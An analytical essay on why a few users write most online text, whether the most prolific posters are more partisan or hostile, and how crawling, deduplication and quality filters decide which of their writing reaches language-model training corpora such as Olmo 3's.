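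None of the 24 data sets covers forum posts. The closest one records how many papers each of 401,445 mathematicians had written. It passed the second step easily, but the power law began only at 133 papers, and 988 of the mathematicians, about one in 400, had written that many. Even among those 988, a lognormal distribution remained plausible.

Recent work on social media has used a less demanding test. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, examined eight collections of posts from X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. They divided each collection into five-day windows and compared how well a power law and an exponential fit each one. The power law nearly always fit better, both for the number of posts users wrote and for the likes and replies they received.

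A better fit than an exponential shows only that the tail is long, and a lognormal would also have fit better. Clauset and colleagues' results suggest that the lognormal is the more important comparison, but Pecile and colleagues did not include it. They also found that posting in some windows, mainly in a collection of tweets about NASA and on YouTube, was more even than it would be under an exponential distribution. They suggest that five days may be too short for extreme differences to build up.

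Their main conclusion is that inequality is largely stable over time. They measured it with a Gini index of log(x + 1) instead of x, because the ordinary index gives values close to 1 when the tail is very long. Their values are therefore not comparable with the ones above. For the number of posts, this index rose in four collections, fell in three, and showed no clear trend in the eighth. The trend test detects a consistent direction however small the changes are, and here they were mostly modest. "Stable" is fair if it means that inequality stayed high and changed little.

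Pecile and colleagues go further and describe inequality as resistant to surface-level interventions. I would not put much weight on that claim, because a pattern that persists without anyone trying to change it may still change if someone tries.

"Power law" is safe as shorthand for the long tail among people who post online, where a few users write a large part of the text and the average is a poor guide to what a typical user writes. But the term does not justify calculating what the top 0.1% wrote from what the top 10% wrote. It also does not establish a cause, since quite different processes produce similar curves.

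### Unequal rates and unequal stays

One explanation is that people differ both in how often they act while they are on a site and in how long they stay, and these differences multiply. Hogg and Szabo (2008), in *Diversity of Online Community Activities*, tested this on Essembly, a political website where users proposed statements and voted on them. Their data cover 15,424 users and 1.3 million votes between August 2005 and December 2006.

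Most users were active for less than a day. The 4,762 who lasted longer stayed an average of 124 days, and each seemed to have about the same small chance of leaving on any given day. Activity rates followed a lognormal distribution with a median of about one action a day and a shape parameter (s) of 1.70. A user two standard deviations above the median on the log scale would act about 30 times a day. How often users acted was almost unrelated to how long they stayed, with a correlation of −0.06.

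Someone who acts once a day for 30 days acts 30 times in total, while someone who acts 30 times a day for 300 days acts 9,000 times. The thirtyfold difference in rate and the tenfold difference in duration multiply to produce a 300-fold difference in activity. Hogg and Szabo found that the number of votes per user was close to a power law with an exponent of 1.45 across all users who voted on at least one user-proposed statement.

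The match to a power law can only be approximate, because a lognormal posting rate multiplied by a length of stay of this kind has a finite mean and variance, which a true power law with that exponent lacks. The product is close to a power law over the range the data cover, but beyond that range it falls off faster.

This may help explain why Reddit's counts look lognormal over one month, while lifetime counts on Wikipedia look more like a power law. Nobody can stay longer than 31 days within a month, so the counts differ mainly because people post at different rates. Over many years, differences in how long people stay active spread the counts further. The comparison is loose because Hogg and Szabo mostly counted votes, which take less effort than comments or edits.

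Their account also doesn't explain why the rates are unequal, beyond suggesting that users differ in dedication. A common explanation for lognormal quantities is that many influences multiply, so people can differ greatly in output without anyone being extraordinary in any single respect. For example, someone with twice the free time, who reads twice as many threads per hour and is twice as likely to reply to each, writes eight times as much.

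### Attention and habit

In *The production and consumption of social media* (2026), Filippas, Horton and colleagues offer an economic motive for posting. They model users who enjoy good content, have limited time to read it, and like getting attention. Users can win an audience by posting things worth reading. They can also agree, in effect, to join each other's audiences, which the paper calls attention bartering. The researchers report that the model's predictions fit data from economists on Twitter, and that surveys of Twitter and Instagram users support the idea of bartering.

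This explains why there are a few prolific posters only if attention also encourages people to post more, so that the extra posts attract more attention and small early differences grow. That is plausible, but Muchnik and colleagues concluded that people's own activity drives their connections, rather than the reverse. They compared how active users were with how many others had contacted them, for example by writing on their personal Wikipedia pages. The data were consistent with a model in which activity determines the average number of contacts and the rest is left to chance, but not with one in which contacts determine activity.

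That inference comes from the pattern of scatter in past records, not from an experiment, and Muchnik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved their method reliable for this kind of data. People who edit an encyclopaedia may also be seeking attention less than people who tweet. Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave randomly chosen users extra attention and then counted their posts.

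Habit could sustain differences in how much people post, even if something else caused them. A person who checks a forum every evening may keep commenting after the original interest has faded. Habit would explain why the same accounts tend to stay at the top, as Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found on Twitter and Facebook, but so would a lasting interest in the subject or a job that leaves evenings free. Comparing users' activity before and after a forced break, such as a long outage, could separate these explanations. If habit had kept them posting, some of them should come back less active, even though their interests and free time had not changed.

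### Moltbook, where programs do the posting

Boredom, pride and routine are less obvious explanations for a skewed distribution on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), a preliminary draft, analyses the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Excluding agents that wrote nothing, the Gini index was 0.84. The fitted exponent was 1.70. Both are within the range one would expect of a human site.

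Inequality was at least as striking in a larger sample. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* reports that the median number of comments per account was one and the mean was 39. One account wrote 120,969 of the 1.54 million comments, or about 8%.

Attention bartering seems to have had little to do with it. When one agent replied to another, the other had ever replied back only about 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 70% for similar measures on some human networks. According to Holtz's figures, 93.5% of comments received no reply. A third of all messages were exact copies of others, many of them advertisements for cryptocurrency.

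Differences in how often agents post and how long they have been on the site would be enough to produce this uneven distribution, even if the agents had no motives at all. A program that runs every minute posts far more than one that runs twice a day. Many agents had probably been on the site for only hours, since more than half of the posts in Holtz's data appeared on 30 January, when the site suddenly became popular.

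Human psychology still had some influence, however. People set up the agents, and some presumably chose how often they ran or told them to advertise. The agents' language models had also learned from human text, which may include human posting habits. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what would happen without human influence, but good evidence that a long tail can arise without the individual motives that explain it on human sites. So a long tail on a human forum is not, by itself, evidence that its busiest members are unusually angry, lonely or committed to a cause.

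## Whether the most active writers hold more extreme views

People who call prolific posters extreme may mean that these posters are more partisan (warmer toward their own party and colder toward the other side), stand further from the centre on issues such as abortion or immigration, write in a more hostile tone, or spread more false news. A poster can have one of these traits without the others.

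The best evidence is that people who post often about politics are more partisan. In representative American surveys from 2020 and 2024, they felt more strongly about the parties than others did, on both Facebook and Twitter/X. There is also good evidence that prolific commenters are more hostile under news articles, especially political ones, but the evidence for Reddit is mixed. Researchers have rarely measured how far prolific posters stand from the centre on issues. False news comes mostly from a tiny group of very active users who are unlike most other very active users.

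### Feelings about the parties

Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used the American National Election Studies, which survey a representative sample of US citizens around each presidential election. After the elections, 7,449 people answered in 2020 and 4,964 in 2024. They rated Democrats and Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Törnberg defines affective polarization as the gap between the two ratings:

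$$\text{affective polarization} \;=\; |FT_{Rep} - FT_{Dem}|$$

A person who rates Democrats 85 and Republicans 10 scores 75. Someone who hates both parties equally scores zero, so the score measures how much a person favors one party over the other rather than how angry they are in general.

On both platforms and in both years, people with higher polarization scores said they posted about politics more often. Average posting fell at every level of polarization between 2020 and 2024, but the link between polarization and posting grew steeper, particularly on Twitter/X.

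Törnberg's explanation is that casual users are leaving while committed partisans keep posting. Total posting fell by nearly half on both platforms, and more Americans used no social media, especially those under 30 and those 65 or older. If the people who stop posting mostly have mild feelings, the remaining posters become more partisan on average, even if nobody's feelings change. However, Törnberg compares two snapshots rather than following individuals, so he can't show who stopped. He also found that posting had become slightly more evenly spread among users, so the most active posters did not gain a larger share.

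He describes online discussion as becoming more "ideologically extreme", which goes further than his evidence. The thermometer measures feelings about the parties, and someone can detest Republicans while holding moderate Democratic views on tax.

Strong partisans can be on either side, and the side that dominated political posts on Twitter/X changed. To estimate the party balance among posts, Törnberg weighted each voter by how often they posted about politics. Someone who posted several times a day counted ten times as much as someone in the lowest category of posters. On this measure, Democratic voters led Republicans by about 56 percentage points in 2020, but Republicans had a modest lead by 2024, a swing of about 73 points.

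The size of that swing is uncertain. Törnberg's 2025 preprint, which used the same surveys, put the Democratic lead in 2020 at about 45 points and the swing at about 50. Presumably few respondents post about politics several times a day, so each one who does has a large effect on the result. In both versions, though, the lead moved from Democrats to Republicans because Democrats kept visiting the site but posted far less, while Republican voters posted nearly as much as before. As a result, Twitter/X users in 2024 still leaned slightly Democratic, but the political posts leaned Republican.

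Twitter has changed a great deal since Pew's 2020 study, in which Democrats were 69% of the most prolific tweeters. Frequent posting about politics is a reason to expect strong feelings about the parties, but it is a poor guide to which party someone prefers unless one also knows the platform and the year.

### People who post a lot and people who post a lot about politics

Some of Pew's other results look like evidence against the view that the most active writers are more extreme. In 2019, Wojcik and Hughes found only modest differences in attitudes between the most active tenth of American Twitter users and the rest, and in 2021 Pew found prolific and less active users broadly similar.

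But those studies ranked people by all their tweets, and only 13% of the tweets in Pew's sample from 2018 and 2019 were about national politics. A woman who tweets 200 times a month about basketball counts as prolific, but we have little reason to expect her to have unusual views on immigration.

The result is different for political tweets alone. Users in that sample with strong feelings for or against Donald Trump wrote about 14 times as many political tweets per person as the other users did. But they were not a fringe group, since they made up 70% of the sample.

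Törnberg found a similar division on Facebook. Frequent visitors were about as interested in politics as other visitors, and only people who posted about politics were noticeably more interested. On Twitter/X, interest in politics rose more steadily with activity, and even frequent visitors were more interested than visitors in general. So whether prolific writers hold more extreme views depends on what they write about. Very active members of a forum about narcolepsy or film reviews may have ordinary political views.

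### Distance from the centre on issues

*The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) offers the closest thing to direct evidence on specific issues. The researchers expected frequent commenters to be more divided by party than the general public, both in overall ideology and on abortion, immigration and the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. They report that people who comment often on Facebook have more polarized opinions and more interest in politics.

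However, the gap between the parties can be wider among frequent commenters without any of them holding more extreme views. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans in the general public support a law, compared with 90% and 10% among frequent commenters. The gap is 40 points among the public and 80 among commenters, but it could be larger only because commenters side with their own party more reliably.

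In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and her colleagues, people who felt out of step with the group wrote more. This only hints that the most active writers hold more extreme views, because in a mostly liberal group, a mild conservative could have felt just as out of step as a revolutionary.

To measure extremity properly, researchers would need to place each person on a scale of positions for each issue, then compare the whole distribution for heavy and light posters. Pew found modest differences in attitudes, which is a reason to expect small gaps if researchers rank people by all their posts. The gaps could be much larger for heavy political posters.

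### Tone in news comments

Hostility is easier to study because researchers can measure it from the comments alone. In their study of Naver News, Kim and Noh trained a classifier on Korean text that people had already labelled, then ran it on a 1% sample of the comments from each of three groups of users. It classified each comment as civil, uncivil (profanity and personal attacks) or hateful (abuse aimed at a social group, such as women or people of a particular religion or region).

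| Commenters on Naver News | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10%, excluding the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

Hateful comments were 2.6 times as common among the most active 1% of commenters as among the least active 40%. The top 1% were barely more uncivil than the rest of the top 10%, and they stood out mainly for abusing social groups.

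Kim and Noh still found the gap when they compared users within news sections, which suggests that active commenters don't look more hostile only because they choose angrier subjects. The gap was widest in politics. They repeated the analysis with four other Korean language models, and all four labelled a larger share of active users' comments hateful. The classifiers probably miss some coded abuse, since Korean writers can easily invent new words by recombining characters, but this would distort the comparison only if active and less active commenters used such words at different rates.

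A rough calculation suggests that heavy commenters could raise the hateful share of a site's comments by about half. Suppose that the top 1% of commenters wrote 27% of the comments and the rest of the top tenth wrote 23%, in line with the shares on Naver, and that everyone else's comments were hateful as often as those of the least active 40%. About 9.7% of all comments would then be hateful, compared with 6.4% if each commenter counted equally. Many comments on Naver would be uncivil or hateful even without the heavy commenters, since 39% of those by the least active users were.

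Kim and colleagues collected every comment on 11,305 articles that 33 news organisations posted on Facebook over 11 days, almost 6.5 million comments in total. They then asked a representative sample of Americans, including people who never comment, to write comments on some of the same articles. Earlier researchers had found that 20% or 30% of comments on a site were uncivil, but disagreed about whether this was a lot, partly because they had nothing to compare it with. Compared with the survey comments, the real Facebook comments were much more toxic.

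Part of that difference may come from the setting, because people are likely to be more polite when they write for researchers than when they argue with strangers. But the survey participants all wrote in the same setting, and those who said they commented often on social media still wrote more toxic comments than the others. This is better evidence that frequent commenters are themselves more hostile, and that the difference isn't only due to Facebook making everyone ruder.

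### Where "3% of accounts, 33% of content" comes from

One statistic about toxic users is often repeated. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, a 2024 review, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that social norms online often seem more extreme than those offline. Assistant Village Idiot's *The Influence of Extreme Outliers at Volume* (2026) quotes them as writing that only 3% of active accounts are toxic but that these accounts produce 33% of all content. The title of beSpacific's post about the review, *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*, makes a different claim, about toxic content only. The 33% is a share of all content, and most of that content is harmless.

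The figures come from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 2.2 billion Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021, kept English comments of 15 to 300 characters, and left out adult subreddits. Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored each comment for severe toxicity from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues called an account abusive if at least one of its comments in those 18 months scored above 0.9.

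By that definition, 929,000 accounts were abusive, or 3.1% of those that commented. They wrote 559 million comments, 33.3% of the total. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 0.8 for these accounts and counted 14 million toxic comments among the 559 million. That is about 2.5%, although the paper gives 2.9%. Either way, about 97% of these accounts' comments were not toxic, and 71% of the accounts had posted only a handful of toxic comments.

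The definition is more likely to capture people who comment often, because each comment is another chance to score above 0.9. Abusive accounts wrote about 600 comments each on average, while the others wrote about 39, and roughly one comment in 1,000 across the site scored above 0.9. If every comment had the same one-in-1,000 chance of scoring that high, an account with 600 comments would have a 45% chance of doing so at least once, and an account with ten comments would have a 1% chance. A small, busy group of "toxic accounts" would therefore appear even if heavy posters were no more toxic per comment than everyone else.

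Testing whether heavy posters are more toxic means starting with activity and then looking at toxicity, as Kim and Noh did on Naver. Kumar and colleagues report one such result, a correlation of only 0.01 between how much an account posted and its toxic behaviour. A few accounts with very high counts can dominate a correlation like this, so there could still be a relationship among the rest. But the 3% and 33% figures are not evidence that Reddit's most active users are its most hostile.

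### How many users people think are toxic

*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the three American studies that Hedrih describes and takes its true figures from the same Reddit data. In one study, participants guessed that 38% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments and that those accounts wrote 38% of everything on Reddit. Those accounts did write 33% of the content, but they made up only about 3% of all accounts, so participants overestimated their number by a factor of 12. The time participants spent on Reddit made no clear difference to their accuracy.

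In another study, participants sorted 20 real comments into severely toxic and not, and mostly agreed with the classifier. They still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments, so they had not simply misunderstood the word "toxic".

How large the error is depends heavily on the threshold. Lee and colleagues recalculated the share of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment using lower cut-offs:

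| Perspective score that counts as severely toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment | Participants' average guess (41%) compared with that share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 3.1% | 13 times as high |
| Above 0.8 | 13.9% | 3 times as high |
| Above 0.7 | 20.6% | 2 times as high |
| Above 0.6 | 29.4% | 1.4 times as high |
| Above 0.5 | 33.1% | 1.25 times as high |

The lower cut-offs exaggerate the number of toxic users. When Kumar and colleagues hand-checked comments from accounts that had never scored above 0.9, they judged only 19% of those scoring above 0.5 to be toxic, and 29% of those above 0.8. The strictest cut-off undercounts toxic users, because the researchers chose it to avoid false alarms, knowing it would miss toxic comments. People overestimate how many users are toxic, but probably by a factor of less than 13.

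Participants made a larger mistake about false news, guessing that 37% of Facebook users had shared ten or more false articles, when fewer than 0.5% had.

In the last study, Lee and colleagues told a randomly chosen group the true figures. This group felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the United States than people who had read about the history of Reddit, but they were no less cynical about other people in general and no more trusting. A wrong impression of how many people write hostile comments therefore seems to affect some of the ways readers see their fellow citizens.

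### Reddit users who were less negative

On some subjects, the most active Reddit users have even looked milder than the least active. Vuorio and Horne studied the comments that mentioned Islam, Muslims or Arabs in January 2015, the month of the terrorist attack on the French satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo*. They added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word, then compared users grouped into quarters by activity. Before, during and just after the attack, the most active quarter was less negative than the least active. By the end of the month, the groups had mostly converged.

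Vuorio and Horne found a similar pattern in October 2014 in discussions about Gamergate, a dispute among video-game fans that became a harassment campaign against women in the industry. Light users were more negative than heavy users, whether or not their comments mentioned the dispute. Vuorio and Horne suggest that people who want to keep talking to others have to be reasonably pleasant, because nobody wants to talk with someone who is always offensive.

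That idea is sensible and could explain why daily users become more polite, but the difference in the Islam comments looks small. According to the totals in the paper, comments by the most active quarter of users contained on average 2.7 more negative words than positive ones, compared with 2.8 more for the least active quarter. The two quarters in between averaged 2.4 and 2.3, so negativity didn't fall steadily as activity rose. Vuorio and Horne's statistical tests did show a steady pattern, but they averaged each user's comments first and adjusted for activity. The least active quarter wrote only 1,179 of the 151,445 comments.

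Counting negative words is also a crude way to measure hostility. "Terrorism" counts as negative whether the writer is attacking Muslims or defending them, and a longer comment has room for more negative words.

These results and the ones from Naver can both be right. The most active quarter of users is a much broader group than the top 1%, and Reddit's subreddits have their own moderators and customs, while Naver's comments are all on news stories. Still, the Reddit results show that heavy posters aren't hostile everywhere online. Their hostility may depend on the platform, the subject and whether they have to keep getting along with the same community.

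### False news

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) examined tweets linking to political news from 664,391 registered American voters who were active on Twitter from August to November 2020. It counted a link as fake news if it led to a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial procedures for checking accuracy. About 0.3% of the voters (2,107 people), whom the paper calls supersharers, posted 80% of the fake news links.

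Supersharers posted an average of 15.9 links to political news a day, compared with 0.3 for the average voter in the study. But most prolific sharers of political news were not supersharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues also examined the 11,199 people who accounted for 80% of the political news from ordinary sources. They posted an average of five political links a day, of which 0.1, or about 2%, led to fake news sites. The share for supersharers was about 18%.

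So most very active people share little false news, even though the people who share most of it are very active. Kumar and colleagues' figures for Reddit have the same limitation, because both studies selected people for bad behaviour and then found that they posted a lot.

Even for supersharers, four out of five political links led to ordinary news sites. The definition of fake news also applies to whole sites, not individual stories, so a true article on a fake news site counts as fake and a false article in a respectable newspaper does not.

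The supersharers were 58 years old on average. Of them, 59% were women, 64% were registered Republicans, and at most about 7% could have been automated. They reached such numbers mainly by retweeting, and three-quarters of their tweets were retweets. This matters for any question about who *writes* online text, because they passed on far more than they wrote. About 5% of the voters followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

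### Strong views, silence or reward

There are three common explanations for why heavy posters might be more partisan or hostile, and all three can be true at once. People with strong views may have more to say, in which case heavy posters should already have been unusual before they posted much. Moderates may fall silent because the arguments put them off, which can make a site more extreme without anyone changing. Or posting may reward outrage, so that people grow harsher as they learn what gets a response. In that case, the same person should write differently after getting more likes.

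Kim and colleagues' survey comments support the idea that people are already hostile before they start commenting on Facebook. Frequent commenters wrote more toxic comments even for a survey, where they couldn't earn likes or shout down opponents. But years of commenting on Facebook could have taught them to write that way, so the comparison can't fully separate character from habit.

There is decent evidence that people fall silent. Political posts on Twitter/X went from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican largely because Democrats stopped posting, not because they became Republicans. This shows how much a site can change just because people stop posting, although those who stopped were not necessarily moderates. In the experiment by Oswald and her colleagues, finding the discussions toxic was associated with silence in some people and more writing in others, so toxicity may drive some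 people away and draw others in.

The evidence for rewards is weaker. Kim and colleagues found that toxic comments on Facebook generally got more likes than civil ones. This shows that a reward exists, but not that it changes how anyone writes. Toxic comments might also get more likes because they appear on the most popular or most divisive articles.

Kim and colleagues showed by experiment that hostility can spread. People who saw especially toxic comments under a Facebook post wrote more toxic comments than people who did not. Other experiments have had mixed results, according to their review, but most of those used invented or edited comments on a single issue, while Kim and colleagues used real comments on many subjects. Someone who spends every evening in comment sections sees far more toxic comments than an occasional visitor, so exposure alone could make heavy posters more hostile.

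In the preliminary draft *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) tested what draws people into a discussion. Working with an American racial justice organisation, they first advertised posts to more than 130,000 Facebook users. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but used likes and similar reactions less often, and the comments were overwhelmingly negative. Women reacted more than men and commented far less. Perhaps people who approve of a post tend to press a button, while people who object tend to comment. If so, the comments would make a post look less popular than it is.

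They then showed some of these posts to about a million new users, randomly varying whether a user saw a post with no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones or one of each. All the comments came from real users, and the researchers hid new ones so that participants couldn't influence each other. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 45% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect.

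The increase was concentrated in conservative areas, where comments opposing a racial justice group probably matched what many readers already thought, so it doesn't establish that disagreement makes people post. Donati and Song accept that the comments may have encouraged readers who agreed as well as provoking those who didn't. The experiment also measured only single responses to an advertisement, so it can't show what makes somebody post thousands of times.

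Kim and Noh's data from Naver could help separate these causes, because they link each user's comments over almost 13 years. Researchers could compare the first ten comments of people who ended up in the top 1% with those of other newcomers. If the first group's comments were already more hostile, the hostility came before the heavy posting. If they were similar at first but became more hostile over the next thousand comments, something about posting probably changed the people who wrote them.

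## Which prolific writers' text reaches a training corpus

Prolific posters' views and tone affect a language model only if their writing reaches its training corpus, and most comments don't. A comment has to be on a page that a crawler can open, be kept when software extracts the page's main text, and pass deduplication and a series of filters. Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use.

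Almost all of these steps act on sites or pages, regardless of who wrote them. They still change prolific posters' share of the corpus because of where and how those people write. The text's route into the corpus is clearest for Olmo 3, since Ettinger and colleagues published how many documents remained after each step.

### Access and crawling

Pages behind a login mostly stay out of a corpus. Sites can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The crawler that Ettinger and colleagues ran to collect academic papers obeyed these files and did not bypass paywalls. When a site shuts crawlers out, nothing posted there is collected, however much each writer wrote, so whether a prolific poster's text gets past this step depends mostly on which sites they chose.

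Access can also change over time. Reddit's programming interface, which lets software fetch posts and comments directly, was once completely open, but Reddit now grants access case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). Until 2023, the Pushshift service let people search and download a copy of the site. Old copies still circulate, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) used one with Reddit's posts and comments in monthly files. Reddit also licenses its text to some AI developers.

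An archive or a licensed feed can hold every comment, including those on pages a crawler would miss. Reddit's top 1% of commenters would then presumably still account for a quarter of the comments. A developer who relies on an old archive gets text from the people who were prolific at the time, some of whom may have left the site long ago.

Most web text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly saves copies of public web pages. Olmo 3 started from 104 of its crawls, which ended in December 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents, each normally one page. If a crawler picks pages at random, it should save about the same fraction of everybody's writing, which leaves prolific posters' share of the text unchanged. It is still more likely to save at least something by a prolific poster, because they appear on more pages.

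### Extracting the main text

A saved web page contains menus, adverts and cookie notices as well as the text people came to read. Extraction software tries to keep only that text, but researchers disagree about whether comments belong to it. *ReScraper* (2026) instructs a language model that grades extractors to count user comments as main content on forums and question-and-answer pages. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt to request the main article, post or discussion, and the prompt lists comments among the things to leave out.

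Neither prompt is known to have shaped a major corpus, but the choice between them could change which prolific posters a model learns from. A rule that keeps forum threads but drops comments under articles would remove the comments of people like the top 1% on Naver News, who wrote the most hateful comments there, while keeping the posts of equally busy members of a gardening forum.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a recent crawl. They estimated that about 72% of comments survive extraction and that 7.2% of ordinary ones then pass Olmo 3's filters, so about one ordinary comment in 20 gets through both steps.

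However, the filters don't seem to remove comments at a higher rate than web pages in general. About 15% of Olmo 3's original documents passed the rule-based filters, and about a third of the web documents left after deduplication reached the final mix. Leaving deduplication aside, about 5% of web documents made it through, slightly below the 7.2% for comments. The comparison is rough because the final mix also depended on topic.

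### Removing duplicates

Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies of whole documents, many of them presumably the same page saved in different crawls, and cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The second deleted near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and left 9.8 billion. The third deleted repeated passages inside documents, each at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words of English), and removed 14% of the remaining text.

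Removing duplicate text should reduce the weight of people who mostly pass on what others wrote, such as the supersharers of false news on Twitter. It also reduces the weight of news agencies somewhat, because a report that 300 newspapers print word for word should count only a few times.

Deduplication misses most short copies. A tweet or a one-line insult is usually under 500 bytes, so if someone pastes it under a thousand articles, nearly all the copies stay in the corpus, provided the pages around them differ. Longer copies can survive too. The third pass ran separately on 57 slices of the collection and kept at least one copy in each, so a 100-word complaint pasted into 10,000 threads might shrink to about 57 copies. Deduplication leaves most original writing intact, so a prolific poster who rarely repeats anything gains a larger share of the corpus as copies of other people's text are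 removed.

### What quality filters do to writers

Rule-based filters remove pages that are very short, very long, repetitive or full of symbols, along with known spam and adult sites. A classifier then gives each remaining page a quality score. Developers train the classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages, so their choice of examples largely determines which writers' pages score highly.

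In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. They trained it to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

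Scores also varied with length, wording and topic. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, doubling a piece's length raised its estimated probability of being "high quality" by about 9 percentage points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by about 5. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

A single forum comment would score low on this test because it is short and personal. But the classifier scores whole pages, and a page with 200 short comments is a long document. A busy political thread might therefore get a high score, which would also apply to the comments by the few people who wrote most of it.

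Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters, some for quality and some for English, on 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creator. Individuals did better than organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. A set of rules from Gopher, a DeepMind model, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Organisations wrote shorter and more repetitive pages, and many of their sites were shops. Within the same topic, individuals still did better on all but one of the filters.

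Occupation mattered as well. When Lucy and her colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-style filter, 38% of the pages by self-described correspondents remained. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, they lost 33% of the pages by home inspectors. How many of frequent bloggers' pages survive depends on the filter. Gopher's rules removed only 19% of the pages in a cluster of blog-like sites, among the lowest rates for any topic. But pages from these sites were among the most heavily removed under a filter that selects for pages resembling Wikipedia's references.

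In the newest of these studies, *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many but not all African Americans use. A classifier found it in 0.007% of the documents in one corpus, 0.18% in another, and an even smaller share in a corpus restricted to educational text. All these shares are far below what the make-up of the US population would suggest. The researchers also ran 16 filters on web text, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with white Americans.

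The true amount is probably even smaller, because the classifier made many mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, a widely used corpus, they found no features of African American Language in more than half of the texts that the classifier had flagged. They thought 51% of the texts that did have such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't look human-written, and the rest included posts from forums and companies' social media accounts. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier had flagged also overlapped with song lyrics. Companies and lyric sites publish a lot, so a corpus can contain text that resembles a community's speech but little that the community's members wrote in everyday life.

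C4 also excluded pages that contained words from a block list of offensive words. This kind of rule is more likely to exclude threads with many comments. If one comment in 100 contains a listed word, a page with 100 comments has a 63% chance of containing at least one such comment, and the rule then removes every comment on the page. It would remove text by some hostile prolific posters and also by the polite people who argued with them.

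None of these three studies sorted writers by how much they write. Gururangan and colleagues scored each newspaper's output as a whole and did not separate it by student. Lucy and colleagues paired each site's self-description with one random page, so a blogger with 3,000 posts counted the same as a blogger with three. Their findings on length suggest that filters favour people who write long pages, but the effect of writing many pages remains unmeasured.

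### Reddit's influence on the filters

Reddit users have also shaped corpora that contain few of their own words. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected the web pages behind links that at least three Reddit users had upvoted. *Know thy corpus!* (2020) notes that OpenWebText, a public imitation of that collection, became part of the training data for another model, RoBERTa. OpenAI then used such pages as examples of quality when filtering data for GPT-3. People who submitted many popular links to Reddit therefore had some influence over which pages counted as good, even if they wrote none of them.

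Olmo 3's quality classifier also relies partly on Reddit. Its examples of good text include conversations with chatbots and ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier should therefore score posts by a prolific poster who patiently explains how fridges work higher than posts by one who mostly trades insults.

### What the final mix contains

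Developers rarely use everything that survives. They repeat some sources and cut others, usually to improve scores on standard tests. The table gives Ettinger and colleagues' proportions for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage.

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Mix divided by available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
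| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with their original mathematical notation | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Forums, social media and published books have no separate rows, so any such text must be among the web pages or PDFs. The last column shows that an average token of code counts three times, while only about half of the available general web text counts at all. This gives programmers who publish a lot of code much more weight in the training data.

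Among the general web pages, Ettinger and her colleagues also gave more weight to science and software. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. Both the topic weighting and the page scoring could increase the share of training text that comes from a prolific writer of clear programming tutorials.

The first model in the same family used forum text more openly. It was trained on Dolma, a 2024 corpus that included forums and social media, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the next model, OLMo 2, used five parts of a later version of Dolma, covering papers, mathematics, code and encyclopaedias. None of the five was a forum, though some forum text presumably still came in with the general web pages.

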